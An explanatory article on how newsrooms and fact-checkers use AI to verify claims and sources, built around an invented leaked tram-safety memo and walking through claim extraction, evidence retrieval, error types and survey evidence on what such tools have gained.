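# Using AI to verify leads and sources in journalism: benefits, errors and conditions for trust

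## What does verifying a lead or a source involve, and where does AI come in?

Verification in journalism means establishing, before publication, whether a claim is true and whether a source is genuine. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that a reporter can check separately. A source is the person, document, recording, dataset or publication that a piece of information comes from. Verification often starts from a lead, which is an unconfirmed tip, rumour, document or observation that may become a story. Reporters have traditionally verified leads with telephone calls, archives and public records. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and newsrooms have also built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do parts of this work, and reporters now use general-purpose chatbots for it too.

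### One lead, five checks

In an invented example, a reporter at a city newspaper receives a photocopied memo on the city transit agency's letterhead. In the memo, a manager writes that a new tram's emergency brake failed a safety test on 12 March and asks colleagues to leave the result out of the annual safety report. The next day, a caller who claims to be an engineer at the agency says that it hid the failure. The reporter now has one lead, two sources (the memo and the caller) and at least three claims: the test took place, the brake failed it, and the agency concealed the result. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, the brake may have failed, but the agency may have told the regulator the same week. The memo could also be a forgery even if the brake did fail the test.

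The reporter first needs to know whether the memo is authentic. Davis (2017), in *Working with Leaks and Whistleblowers, Part Two*, a guide for the Society of Environmental Journalists, gives the usual questions: is the document on letterhead, is it signed, and will the signer acknowledge it? Davis adds that the more anonymous the source, the more authentication the document needs. Anyone with a scanner can copy a letterhead and a signature, so the signer's answer matters most. The reporter can also compare the document with others. When The Guardian obtained secret military logs from Afghanistan in 2010, its team worked out the meaning of more than 400 abbreviations and acronyms. It then authenticated the logs against other records and sources, according to the paper's own account in Columbia Journalism Review. For the tram memo, the reporter could check whether the agency numbers its memos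 this way and whether that manager held that job in March.

It is harder to confirm that the caller is who they say they are. An account given over the telephone depends almost entirely on the caller's credibility, whereas a document, as Davis points out, does not usually depend on the credibility of the person who passed it on. (The voice may also be synthetic, which is a separate problem.) The reporter can look for the name in a staff directory, ask to see a staff pass, and ask whether the caller stood beside the track, read the test log or heard talk in the canteen. Ringing back through the agency's switchboard would confirm the job, but might also expose the caller to their employer. The fact-checking team at dpa, the German news agency, tries to support its conclusions with at least two independent sources. The memo and the caller may count as only one if the caller posted the memo.

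To find out whether the test took place, the reporter needs evidence beyond both of them, such as a test log, a contractor's invoice or a second engineer who was there. The memo is useful even before anyone has authenticated it, because documents often refer to other records, which the reporter can then request under freedom of information law. The caller might also send a phone video of the tram overrunning its mark. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises reporters to assume at first that such material is inaccurate or taken out of context. They should then establish its original source, place and date, and learn what they can about the uploader before making contact.

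The transit agency must also have a chance to answer, both out of fairness and because its answer is evidence. The New York Times took the Afghanistan documents to the White House before publication, and Columbia Journalism Review's *How WikiLeaks Outsourced the Burden of Verification* (2010) argued that this was one of several steps that removed doubts about whether the documents were genuine. The agency might deny everything, or it might reply that the brake passed a repeat test two days later. The memo would then still be authentic, but the story would be much less serious.

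Finally, the reporter looks for earlier coverage. Another outlet may have investigated the same rumour and found nothing to support it. If other outlets reported it, their articles prove little until the reporter knows their sources, since they may all have relied on the same caller.

### Checking before publication, and checking what others have published

The word "fact-checking" has two meanings. One is verification as described above, which a newsroom does on its own work before readers see it. The other is publishing articles, called fact-checks, that judge claims already in circulation, as PolitiFact does in the United States and Full Fact does in Britain. At dpa, a fact-check ideally has three parts: the claim, the evaluation and the facts. Teresa Dapp, who heads the team there, described fact-checks to Leuschner (2026) as "products in their own right".

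The difference matters for judging AI because many tests of AI systems use published fact-checks, which come with a professional verdict to compare against. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes one such test, which ran 15 AI models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Those claims were public and had all been written about already, whereas nobody has written about the tram brake. dpa does not publish fact-checks that rest solely on anonymous sources, so a lead like this one would be unlikely to reach a test set until a reporter had investigated it.

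The most thorough form of verification is the line-by-line check that some magazines run. *Word by Word, Line by Line* (Rolzhausen, 2023) describes how The Atlantic does it. The author annotates the draft with sources or walks the checker through it, and the checker asks what worries the author most. The checker then underlines every fact in red pencil, marks legally risky passages for triple-checking, and goes to the sources, sometimes talking for hours with one person in the piece. After consulting outside experts, the checker discusses each problem with the author and suggests alternative wording. Checking a very short article takes a few hours, while a legally fraught one can take months. In Nieman Storyboard (2025), a former intern recalls the paper version, in which each highlighted fact had a number that matched a printed document or a person's phone number.

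Rolzhausen's own example, a 2015 article about the Islamic State, shows why checkers call sources. The draft attributed a statement about the group's leaders to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian who guided foreigners to join it. Cerantonio explained by phone that the statement came from someone he communicated with in chat rooms, and the magazine rewrote the line. Cerantonio himself had made a stronger statement, that the leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they did not appoint a caliphate. When asked about it directly, he moderated his stance, and two other people quoted in the article also found the wording too strong. Comparing the draft with the author's notes would not have revealed the problem, because Cerantonio had in fact said it.

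Few newsrooms can afford this. Full-time fact-checkers are now rare, according to GIJN, and reporters mostly check their own stories. GIJN's guide advises them to ask of any doubtful statement whether they can say with confidence that it is true, whether their evidence would persuade a sceptic, and whether they can imagine counter-evidence that would force a correction. The caller's word alone would not persuade a sceptic. Newspapers that have spare editors rely on spot checks, which NC State's teaching material calls the newspaper model.

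Even the German weekly Der Spiegel, which had a 70-person fact-checking department in 2017, cannot check every article fully. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team* reports that University of Hamburg researchers once counted 1,153 corrections from the department in a single issue. But when an online article goes out in half an hour, the checkers cover only dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources. The department doesn't check many Spiegel articles at all, which led the magazine to experiment with AI.

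### The AI systems involved

Most current tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs. Without web search, a chatbot can draw only on its training and on whatever the user types or uploads. It could explain how engineers test tram brakes, or point out that two paragraphs of the memo contradict each other, but it would have no information about a test last month. With web search, the system runs queries, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. It can then draw on recent news and public records, along with whatever else is on the web.

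A reporter can also use an LLM to search a chosen set of documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and then answers from them. Given 4,000 pages of the transit agency's minutes and contracts, a RAG tool could list the passages that mention the emergency brake, with page references for the reporter to open. *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* (Kessler, 2026) announced a news platform on which reporters will use AI to find stories in large document collections. Kessler, who had spent nearly 15 years rating politicians' false statements, founded it with the journalist Ron Suskind.

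Der Spiegel's prototype combines several of these functions. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, a checker pastes in an article and an LLM extracts the factual statements. The system compares each statement with the model's knowledge and with web results, then gives it a confidence score. People then investigate the statements that score low. The developers also planned to connect the prototype to the magazine's press database.

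Claim-monitoring systems scan speeches, broadcasts and social media for statements worth checking, or for repeats of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. They mostly serve organisations that publish fact-checks, but one could also alert the tram reporter when the agency's director announces on the radio that every vehicle has passed its tests.

Image and audio analysis software can search for earlier copies of a picture, help work out where and when it was taken, look for signs of manipulation, or transcribe a recording. Some of this software now runs with little supervision. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, left an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) running overnight to check 82 photographs from X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent reported that the shelf behind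 them held copies of the game's Xbox edition, which was not released in North America until June 2005.

All of these systems make mistakes, and three terms help distinguish them. A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI system that neither its evidence nor the facts support. For example, a chatbot asked about the memo adds that the state regulator fined the agency in April, when there was no fine. A miss is a false claim that the checker passes as true, as when the tool marks the memo's account as correct although the brake passed its test. A false alarm is a true claim that the checker flags as doubtful, as when the test did take place but the tool flags it because no web page mentions it.

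*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) observes that hallucinations do most damage when they sound right, since readers easily catch the absurd ones. AI tools also miss false claims even when a search would find the correct answer. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims then circulating online, and got misinformation back both before and after it had published articles about those claims. For leads, false alarms, in which a tool doubts a true story, deserve more attention than they usually get. If the agency really did hide the test, there will be nothing about it on the web, and a tool that treats a lack of coverage as a reason for doubt will rate unreported stories as less credible.

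### From ClaimBuster to chatbots

Automated fact-checking began with choosing what to check. ClaimBuster, introduced in 2015 by researchers led from the University of Texas at Arlington, scored each sentence of a text from 0 to 1 for how much it deserved a check, according to *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (2019). Arslan, Hassan and colleagues later released 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016 in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020). Human coders had sorted them into non-factual, factual but unimportant ("I am a son of a Methodist minister") and check-worthy ("he voted against that 127 times"). ClaimBuster also queried search engines and databases and looked for matches among earlier fact-checks, and Full Fact's Live system did similar matching, according to *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room*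 (2019). Adair, Stencel and colleagues reported in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* that such algorithms saved journalists considerable time during the 2018 US midterm elections by sifting online material. Judging whether a claim was true proved much harder. In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues created 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia and tested whether software could label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Their best system chose the right label with the right evidence 31.87% of the time. LLMs then changed the method, because one general model could read a claim, look for evidence and write a verdict. Early results were poor. In *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (2023), Abels gave ChatGPT 40 claims, and its ratings matched PolitiFact's half the time. By November 2026, Arya, Yenne and Kumar were comparing an LLM system with web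 search against seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than a day old, in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026). Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely AI-driven process by the middle of 2027, but concedes that the agent's output still needs human validation. Fact-checkers class AI as a supporting tool and refuse to see it as acting independently, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking*.

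### Which of the memo checks fit on a screen

Each of the five checks on the tram story involves some comparing of texts and files, which software can attempt, and some work that requires a person to ask questions, meet someone or obtain something. The share of each varies a good deal between checks.

| Check | Work with text and files | Work away from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Is the memo authentic? | Compare its format, job titles, dates and abbreviations with other agency documents | Ask the signer whether they wrote it |
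| Is the caller who they say? | Search staff lists, professional registers and past mentions of the name | Meet the caller, see proof of employment, find out how they know |
| Did the test take place? | Search minutes, contracts and test schedules that the reporter already holds or that are public | Obtain unreleased records and talk to people who were at the track |
| What does the agency answer? | Compare the reply with the agency's earlier statements | Put the allegation to the agency and press for specifics |
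| Has anyone reported it before? | Search news archives and the web | Ask other reporters what their stories rested on |

Only the search for earlier coverage can be done almost entirely on a screen. Confirming the caller's identity and getting the agency's answer depend mostly on conversations. Checking the memo takes both, because a careful forger can get every detail of the format right. The third check can come to involve more screen work as the reporting goes on. A web search won't find the test log while it is only on the agency's own server. Once the agency releases the log in response to a records request, the reporter can use software to help compare its dates, vehicle numbers and recorded result with those in the memo.

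## How does an AI system check a claim, step by step?

Most AI systems check claims in stages, each using the output of the one before. They split the text into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, choose which claims to check, write search queries, retrieve and rank evidence, compare the evidence with the claim, and return a verdict with a reason and a link.

Some tools combine several stages. Media Lab's *DoppelCheck* describes a browser tool for journalists whose Keypoint Assistant extracts the main points of a text. Its Sourcefinder Assistant searches internal and external sources for relevant documents, and its Crosschecker Assistant compares the main points with those documents. Research systems follow similar steps. InFact, which uses LLMs at every stage, finished ahead of 20 other teams in a claim-verification contest, according to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal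 AI Lab Wins Fact-Checking Challenge* (2024).

Suppose the tram reporter has drafted a paragraph about the new tram's emergency brake. One sentence reads, "It failed a safety test on 12 March, according to an internal memo, but the agency left the result out of its annual safety report." The reporter pastes the paragraph into a checking tool that can search the web.

### From a sentence to a list of claims

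The tool first splits the draft into separate claims, usually by instructing an LLM to list them. This sentence contains at least two: "It failed a safety test on 12 March" and "The agency left the result out of its annual safety report."

If an LLM drops the words "according to an internal memo" from a claim, it turns "X says that P" into plain "P", an error called attribution drift. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), an evaluation of LLMs on journalism tasks with documents, lists this among the errors that newsrooms need procedures to catch. But keeping the words can be just as misleading. "According to an internal memo, the brake failed" is true if such a memo exists, so a tool that has the memo could mark the claim as supported without checking whether the brake failed. It is safer to list "the memo says the brake failed" and "the brake failed" as separate statements and check both.

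Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose meaning. The "but" in the reporter's sentence suggests that the agency hid the result on purpose. Neither claim contains that suggestion, so the tool won't check it, even though the agency's lawyers would probably object to it first.

Next, the tool rewrites each claim so that someone who hasn't seen the draft can understand it. It takes in the claim and the surrounding text, and should produce something like "The emergency brake of the city transit agency's new tram failed a safety test on 12 March 2026." To do this, the LLM has to work out what "it" refers to, which agency the reporter means and which year. If it takes "it" to mean the whole tram, a certificate showing that the tram passed its general inspection will later seem to refute the claim. The LLM may also add a detail from its training, such as the wrong manufacturer. These mistakes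 are hard to spot if the later stages use only the rewritten claim.

The tool then chooses which claims to check by shortening or ranking the full list. This matters most to organisations that monitor hours of other people's speech. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes an experiment in which a generative model reads video transcripts and picks out snippets about health that make specific claims, give specific advice or use emotive language. The software ranks the snippets but does not judge whether a claim is true. Fact-checkers watch those parts of the video before deciding whether to check anything. Full Fact also found that a generative model needs far fewer examples to learn from than its earlier approach, which makes it easier to adapt to other languages.

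A newsroom checking its own draft can use a filter that lets more claims through for checking, since it is responsible for every statement it prints. The tool could still leave out a claim without anyone noticing. For example, a filter might treat the date of the brake test as minor, but if the tram was still at the factory on 12 March, the memo is in serious doubt. A list of the skipped claims would let the reporter see what still needs checking.

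### Finding evidence

For each remaining claim, the LLM writes one or more search queries. For the brake claim, these might be "tram emergency brake test failed March 2026" and "new tram safety test results", each with the agency's name added. The wording strongly affects which documents the search finds. The agency's engineers may write "track brake" where the memo says "emergency brake", so a search for the memo's phrase could miss their documents. A query containing "failed" will also tend to return pages about failures and may miss a notice that the brake passed.

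The search takes the queries and returns passages of text. A keyword search looks for passages that contain the same words as the query. Many systems also use embeddings to find passages that have a similar meaning but use different words. An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes vectors for all the passages in a collection beforehand, then computes one for the claim or query and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to it.

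The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the system multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A result of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Say the brake claim has the vector (3, 4, 0), and the collection holds three passages:

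| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The tram's emergency brake passed its safety test on 12 March." | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| "Car 7 overran the permitted stopping distance on the track brake." | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| "The agency will repaint 40 tram stops this spring." | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 |

For the passage about car 7, the products are 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 0 × 0, which add up to 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, because the square root of 3² + 4² is 5. The similarity is therefore 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The passage shares only the word "brake" with the query "emergency brake failed safety test", so a keyword search could easily miss it.

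The passage with the highest score contradicts the claim. That is fine for retrieval, because the reporter needs to see evidence on both sides, but a similarity score can't show whether the claim is true. A related problem arises when researchers use similarity scores to grade the text that LLMs produce. A text can score highly and still be factually wrong, according to *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025).

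Embeddings are also poor at distinguishing texts that differ only in a number. The test logs for car 7 and car 8 might get almost identical vectors, so many systems also run a keyword search. A ranking model then processes the claim together with each passage and puts the most useful passages at the top. Ideally the ranking also accounts for each passage's source, so that a test log ranks above an anonymous forum post. If the tool passes on only the top ten passages, it may miss a decisive one ranked twelfth. Five copies of the same press release can also fill half the list. Systems usually split long documents before computing the vectors, which can separate a test result from its date.

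When a claim has been circulating for a while, the search may turn up a published fact-check. Full Fact labels its fact-checks with a standard markup called ClaimReview, which helps them appear beyond its own website. No fact-check exists about the brake. Suppose the search returns a press release about the new trams, the agency's annual safety report, published in April, and board minutes that mention "further brake testing" in March.

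### Comparing the evidence and giving a verdict

The LLM now compares the claim with one passage at a time and labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The press release does neither. The minutes are harder to label. They mention further testing but no failure, and engineers also run planned tests in series. An LLM might still reason that the agency would only need further testing if the brake had failed, and wrongly count the minutes as support. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that most hallucinations in its tests were of this type. The models seldom made up facts, but they added analysis and characterisations that the documents did not support. These errors were subtle enough to get past a casual review.

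The claim that the agency left a failed brake test out of the safety report depends on the claim that the brake failed. If the brake passed, the report would also contain no failed test. A tool that checks the two claims separately could mark the omission as supported because the report lists no failed test, even though the failure itself is unconfirmed.

In the last stage, the LLM combines these comparisons into a verdict, a reason and a link. Rahman and colleagues give supported, refuted and inconclusive as typical verdicts. For the brake claim, a good answer would be "Inconclusive. Board minutes mention brake testing in March but give no result," with a link to the right page of the minutes. The LLM can still make mistakes at this stage, for instance by counting several copies of one report as independent confirmation. It may also link to a real page that does not contain what the reason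 attributes to it, so the reporter has to open the link and check.

### Searching once or searching repeatedly

A single-pass system goes through the stages once, so it never finds evidence that its first set of queries missed. An agent can search, read the results, work out what is still unknown and search again. Rahman and colleagues mention this iterative retrieval, along with splitting up claims, as a way to handle long or complex claims.

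In the tram example, an agent might first find the manufacturer's name in the press release. A search for that name could lead to the purchase contract, which lists the tests every vehicle must pass and uses the term "track brake". A search for that term could turn up a schedule with a braking test on 12 March. The agent would then have evidence that the agency had planned a test for that day, but no evidence of the result.

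A well-designed agent also looks for evidence against the claim. It might search for an approval certificate, a statement that the brake passed, or a delivery record showing that the tram arrived after 12 March. Users can ask for this, as Caulfield does with a prompt that takes the model through several rounds. Otherwise, an agent may stop once it finds something that looks like support.

Repeated searching takes longer, costs more and brings in more pages, including bad ones. An early mistake can also shape every later query. If the agent settles on the wrong manufacturer in the first round, it may collect a consistent set of documents about another company's trams. Developers therefore have to limit the number of rounds, and the agent needs a way to report that it reached the limit without an answer.

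### "No evidence found" and "false"

A system can call the brake claim false only if it has evidence that contradicts it, such as a log showing that the brake passed on 12 March. "No evidence found" describes only the result of a search, which depends on where the system looked.

Finding nothing can still be informative if there would almost certainly be something to find. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 50% chance that the brake failed. If the agency hid the failure, the chance of finding no coverage is perhaps 98%. If the brake didn't fail, assume that there would be no coverage of a failure at all. After an empty search, the probability that it failed is

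(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.495

The search has lowered the probability by half a percentage point. The result is very different for a tip that an airliner crashed at the city's airport yesterday, even if the starting probability is again 50%. If that tip were true, the chance of finding no coverage would be at most 1%. If a search finds none, the same calculation gives a probability of about 1%, and the reporter can reasonably drop the tip. A tool that treats the two empty searches alike will badly misjudge one of the tips.

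Some claims also can't be verified by searching the web. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by LLMs, uses a five-point scale for how much work it takes to verify an article's central claims. At level 1 an article is trivial to debunk, and at level 2 a few public sources are enough. Level 3 requires hours of research or specialist reading, and level 4 requires expert consultation or restricted data. Level 5 covers articles with several claims that each need an expert, some of which may be impossible to verify. The brake claim would be at level 4 as long as the test log stays on the agency's server. More searching may still help the reporter decide which records to request.

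A system needs to be able to abstain, or decline to give a verdict. If its instructions allow only "true" or "false", it has to guess, and LLMs tend to guess even when they have other options. An abstention is more useful if the system lists where it searched and which record would settle the question. A person must then check the claim, so a tool that abstained on every difficult claim would make few errors but save little work.

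### How errors accumulate

Even a system whose stages all work well can fail fairly often as a whole. If five stages each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If a check has five stages and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five would succeed for about 77% of claims. In a draft with 40 claims, about nine would then have an error in at least one stage. With seven stages, the overall success rate would fall to about 70%. For all five stages to succeed 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

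Independence means that a failure at one stage doesn't change the probability of a failure at another, which is doubtful here. An obscure local event is hard to write queries for, and the evidence about it is scarcer and easier to misread. If the same LLM handles several stages, one misunderstanding of "track brake" can affect them all.

The more often the stages fail on the same claims, the more claims come through without any error. If all five stages fail on exactly the same claims, 95% of claims come through intact. If no two stages fail on the same claim, only 75% do, so the 77% figure is close to the worst case. This is limited reassurance for a reporter, because failures are likely to cluster on the new and poorly documented claims that leads consist of.

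An error at one stage doesn't always produce a wrong verdict either. An agent may follow a bad query with a better one. A system can also be right by accident. If it counts the board minutes as proof that the brake failed, and the brake did fail, the verdict is correct but the reporter still has no evidence to publish. Testing complete systems is therefore a better guide to accuracy than multiplying the success rates of the stages.

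### Der Spiegel's checking tool

Der Spiegel's prototype follows much the same sequence. It returns the article to the fact-checker with possible errors highlighted, and suggests corrections and sources to consult. The Online News Association notes that the prototype contained only parts of the planned design.

The confidence score determines what the fact-checkers look at first, but it has some weaknesses. A low score can mean either that the tool found a contradiction or that it found nothing, and the fact-checker has to look at the sources to tell which. A high score can also be wrong, in which case the tool doesn't flag the statement for further investigation. The score also draws partly on what the LLM learned in training, which may be out of date and which the fact-checker can't trace to a source. Der Spiegel concluded from the project that human involvement remains crucial and that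 journalism needs a customised system that puts accuracy ahead of plausibility. Data protection was also a concern, particularly if fact-checkers want to use the tool with exclusive or confidential material.

The checking tool did not yet search the magazine's press archive, although access to it could help with retrieval. The archive holds millions of articles, 90% of which are not on the open web, Ole Reissmann, the Spiegel group's AI director, told Nicoud (2024) in *Meet the AI leaders*. The fact-checking department had already built a separate feature that lets staff search the archive by asking questions in ordinary language. During a debate about conscription, it found around 250 articles on military service, and staff could use it to summarise them, build timelines and find contradictions between them.

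The latest public information on the tool's status appears to date from autumn 2024, when it was in beta and Der Spiegel was considering a wider rollout. Online News Association's *ONA Weekly #533* (2024) invited journalists to a session with the tool's developers on 1 November 2024. The department has continued to work on AI since. Its AI project manager, Gerret von Nordheim, became its deputy head in September 2025, according to Medientage's *Dr. Gerret von Nordheim*. Der Spiegel's July 2026 job advertisement for a Middle East fact-checker, *Fact-Checker (m/w/d) Nahost*, lists a willingness to train in research methods that use AI, but does not mention the checking tool. The department still checks finished articles before publication, including their pictures and graphics.

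## What do newsrooms hope to gain, and what have they gained so far?

Newsrooms hope that AI will help them find more claims worth checking, work faster, search document collections too large to read, and handle languages their reporters don't speak. Some also hope it will raise questions a reporter didn't think to ask, or let outlets without fact-checkers do some checking. Many journalists now use AI for these purposes, but hardly anyone has measured how much it helps. *Fact-Checking Automation* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024) noted that researchers had evaluated such tools inside newsrooms in only a few cases. Most available figures come from surveys of users or from the organisations that build the tools.

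Fact-checking organisations want help from AI partly because they are short of staff. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide, about 4% fewer than in the previous June. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 38.3% had cut full-time staff during 2025, and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

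### What fact-checkers use AI for

In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, the share of organisations that did not use AI at all fell from 20% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025. Research and information gathering was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%, while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. AI tools were part of the workflow for 53.3%, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them.

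Interviews show more clearly what "research" means in practice. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations that operate in 41 countries. Some used existing AI models, while others had developed their own systems or offered the public a fact-checking chatbot. A companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), lists the tasks they gave to AI, including transcription, summaries, evidence gathering and the search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. The fact-checkers left the verdict to people, and one said that AI alone "should not decide what is true or false". They complained of hallucinations, sources they could not trace, high costs and uneven performance across languages. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so they describe experience with older models.

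Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, had asked similar questions of 38 people at 29 organisations between October 2023 and January 2024. They sorted the answers by how far each use had developed. The uses closest to verification were:

| Stage in 2023–24 | Uses |
|---|---|
| In use | Transcription, translation, finding leads, summarising documents, analysing images, assisted search |
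| In development | Checking drafts for errors, live fact-checking, chatbots that answer questions sent to a tip line |
| Hoped for | Background research on a subject, detecting AI-generated content, tracing where an item came from, fact-checking with retrieved evidence |

When organisations were at different stages of adopting a use, Wolfe and Mitra recorded the most advanced stage, so a use they list as "in use" may not have been common. The two studies also had different interviewees and can't show how quickly any use spread. In both, AI entered fact-checking through tasks where a person can compare the output with a recording or document.

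In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 73% of organisations thought AI would still play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share that expected it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. Caulfield's forecast of a largely AI-driven process by mid-2027 is therefore a minority view in the profession. In journalism more widely, specialised verification tools have not spread far. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in newsrooms, found that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google because in-house verification tools take a long time to learn.

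### Finding claims worth checking

The best-documented gain is in how much public speech an organisation can monitor for doubtful claims. Full Fact's software takes in daily newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. It turns speech into text and splits everything into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. One person spending five seconds on each sentence would need about 460 hours to read them all.

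Several models then narrow this down. One, trained on 10,000 articles labelled by people, sorts articles into 17 topics, such as health and education. Another labels the type of claim in each sentence, such as a quantity ("GDP has risen by x%"), cause and effect, or a prediction. The software drops predictions because fact-checkers can't verify them. Full Fact says this labelling cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. The software also identifies who is making each claim and scores the claim's "checkworthiness", which is how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Fact-checkers start the morning with the highest-scoring claims, arranged by topic.

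A newer component estimates how much harm a claim could do. It weighs how wrong the claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it, according to *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025). The method draws on work by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check, who studied how falsehoods had led to events such as attacks on health workers during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In February 2025 Full Fact wrote that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model can answer reliably. But to score how wrong a claim is, the software has to estimate whether it is true. The estimate only affects which claims fact-checkers see first, though a harmful falsehood that the model scores as true could end up far down the list.

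The software also looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. An early version compared sentence vectors and often confused different people or places, so Full Fact added a component that recognises names and trained another model to predict whether two sentences match. When several MPs repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, the software's alerts let Full Fact ask them to correct the record.

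People do everything after that. They decide which claims to investigate, trace statistics to their source, offer the speaker a right of reply and write the article, which colleagues review. In one case, the software flagged a newspaper's misreporting of a study on prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted the newspaper, which also published a correction. In another case, the software found the section of a two-hour podcast that contained vaccine misinformation, which saved someone from listening to the whole recording.

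By early 2025, more than 40 organisations in 30 countries were using the tools, in three languages, and fact-checkers had used them to monitor 12 national elections in 2024. Use has since fallen to 29 organisations in 14 countries, according to Full Fact's annual review for 2025. Part of the reason is probably that Google withdrew its funding, which had come to more than £1 million in the previous year. Nyariki reports that Full Fact then began offering subsidised licences to American newsrooms ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

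No team of people could scan a third of a million sentences a day, so the software does increase coverage. But that figure is only the amount of text the software takes in. To judge how good the coverage is, a newsroom would also need to know how many important claims the software ranked too low for anyone to notice. Monitoring also finds only what people have said in public, so it would not have turned up the memo about the tram's emergency brake.

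### Working faster

The closest evidence to a measured gain in speed comes from a pilot with the Arab Fact-Checking Network. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that more than 25 of the network's members used Full Fact's tools, and 15 of them completed surveys before and after. Thirteen of the 15 said the tools had significantly sped up their work, and 13 could monitor more outlets than before. Twelve could now check speeches as they happened, including seven that could not do so at all before.

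Before the pilot, only one organisation surveyed typically spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring. Afterwards, eight said they could extract the claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour. The improvement is probably real, but the two answers may not cover the same work, because extracting claims is only part of monitoring. At least ten organisations that used the tools did not complete both surveys, and they may have found the tools less useful. Full Fact also evaluated its own product, without a comparison group.

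The network's members published more than 145 fact-checks with the tools' help over four months. If 25 organisations took part throughout, that is about one and a half each per month, some of which they might have published anyway. The members lost access in 2025 because of the cuts in Google's funding, and Rawan Damen, head of the organisation that leads the network, said that specialists had gone back to labour-intensive manual work. Her complaint suggests that members had found the tools useful.

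Developers' own estimates tend to be higher. Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, built a tool called ClaimHunter that followed the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians and sent an alert when one of them made a factual claim. Its chief technology officer, Rubén Míguez, told a panel covered by PolitiFact that the tool was saving 90% of the time spent on political monitoring. He may well be right, since an alert replaces a lot of scrolling, but monitoring is only part of a fact-check. If it takes two hours of a ten-hour job, a 90% saving shortens the job by 18%.

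The evidence from ordinary newsrooms is thinner. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) studied Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election. All four managers interviewed said that internal AI tools had made journalistic work more efficient, but the interviews with journalists only partly supported this. One journalist at Dagbladet had used AI to go through the party programmes, most of which he had read but could not remember word for word. This was a sensible use because he knew the material well enough to notice an odd answer.

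None of these figures comes from timing the same verification task with and without AI. A proper comparison would also have to include the time people spend reviewing the AI's output.

### Searching documents and archives

AI can make an investigation possible when there are too many documents for reporters to read. Reuters journalists took tens of thousands of photographs of documents from the security forces of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Their colleague Allison Martell built AI tools to translate, index and search them. The reporters used the results to expose a plan to hide evidence of atrocities by moving a mass grave, as Ryan McNeill of Reuters explained at a conference summarised in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

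When a search tool leads reporters to a story, the published story is evidence of a gain, but it doesn't show what the search missed. Reporters can open and check any document the tool finds, but they may never learn of a relevant page that it leaves out. They can accept that risk when they are looking for a story. It is more serious when they want to write that the files contain no order signed by a particular official.

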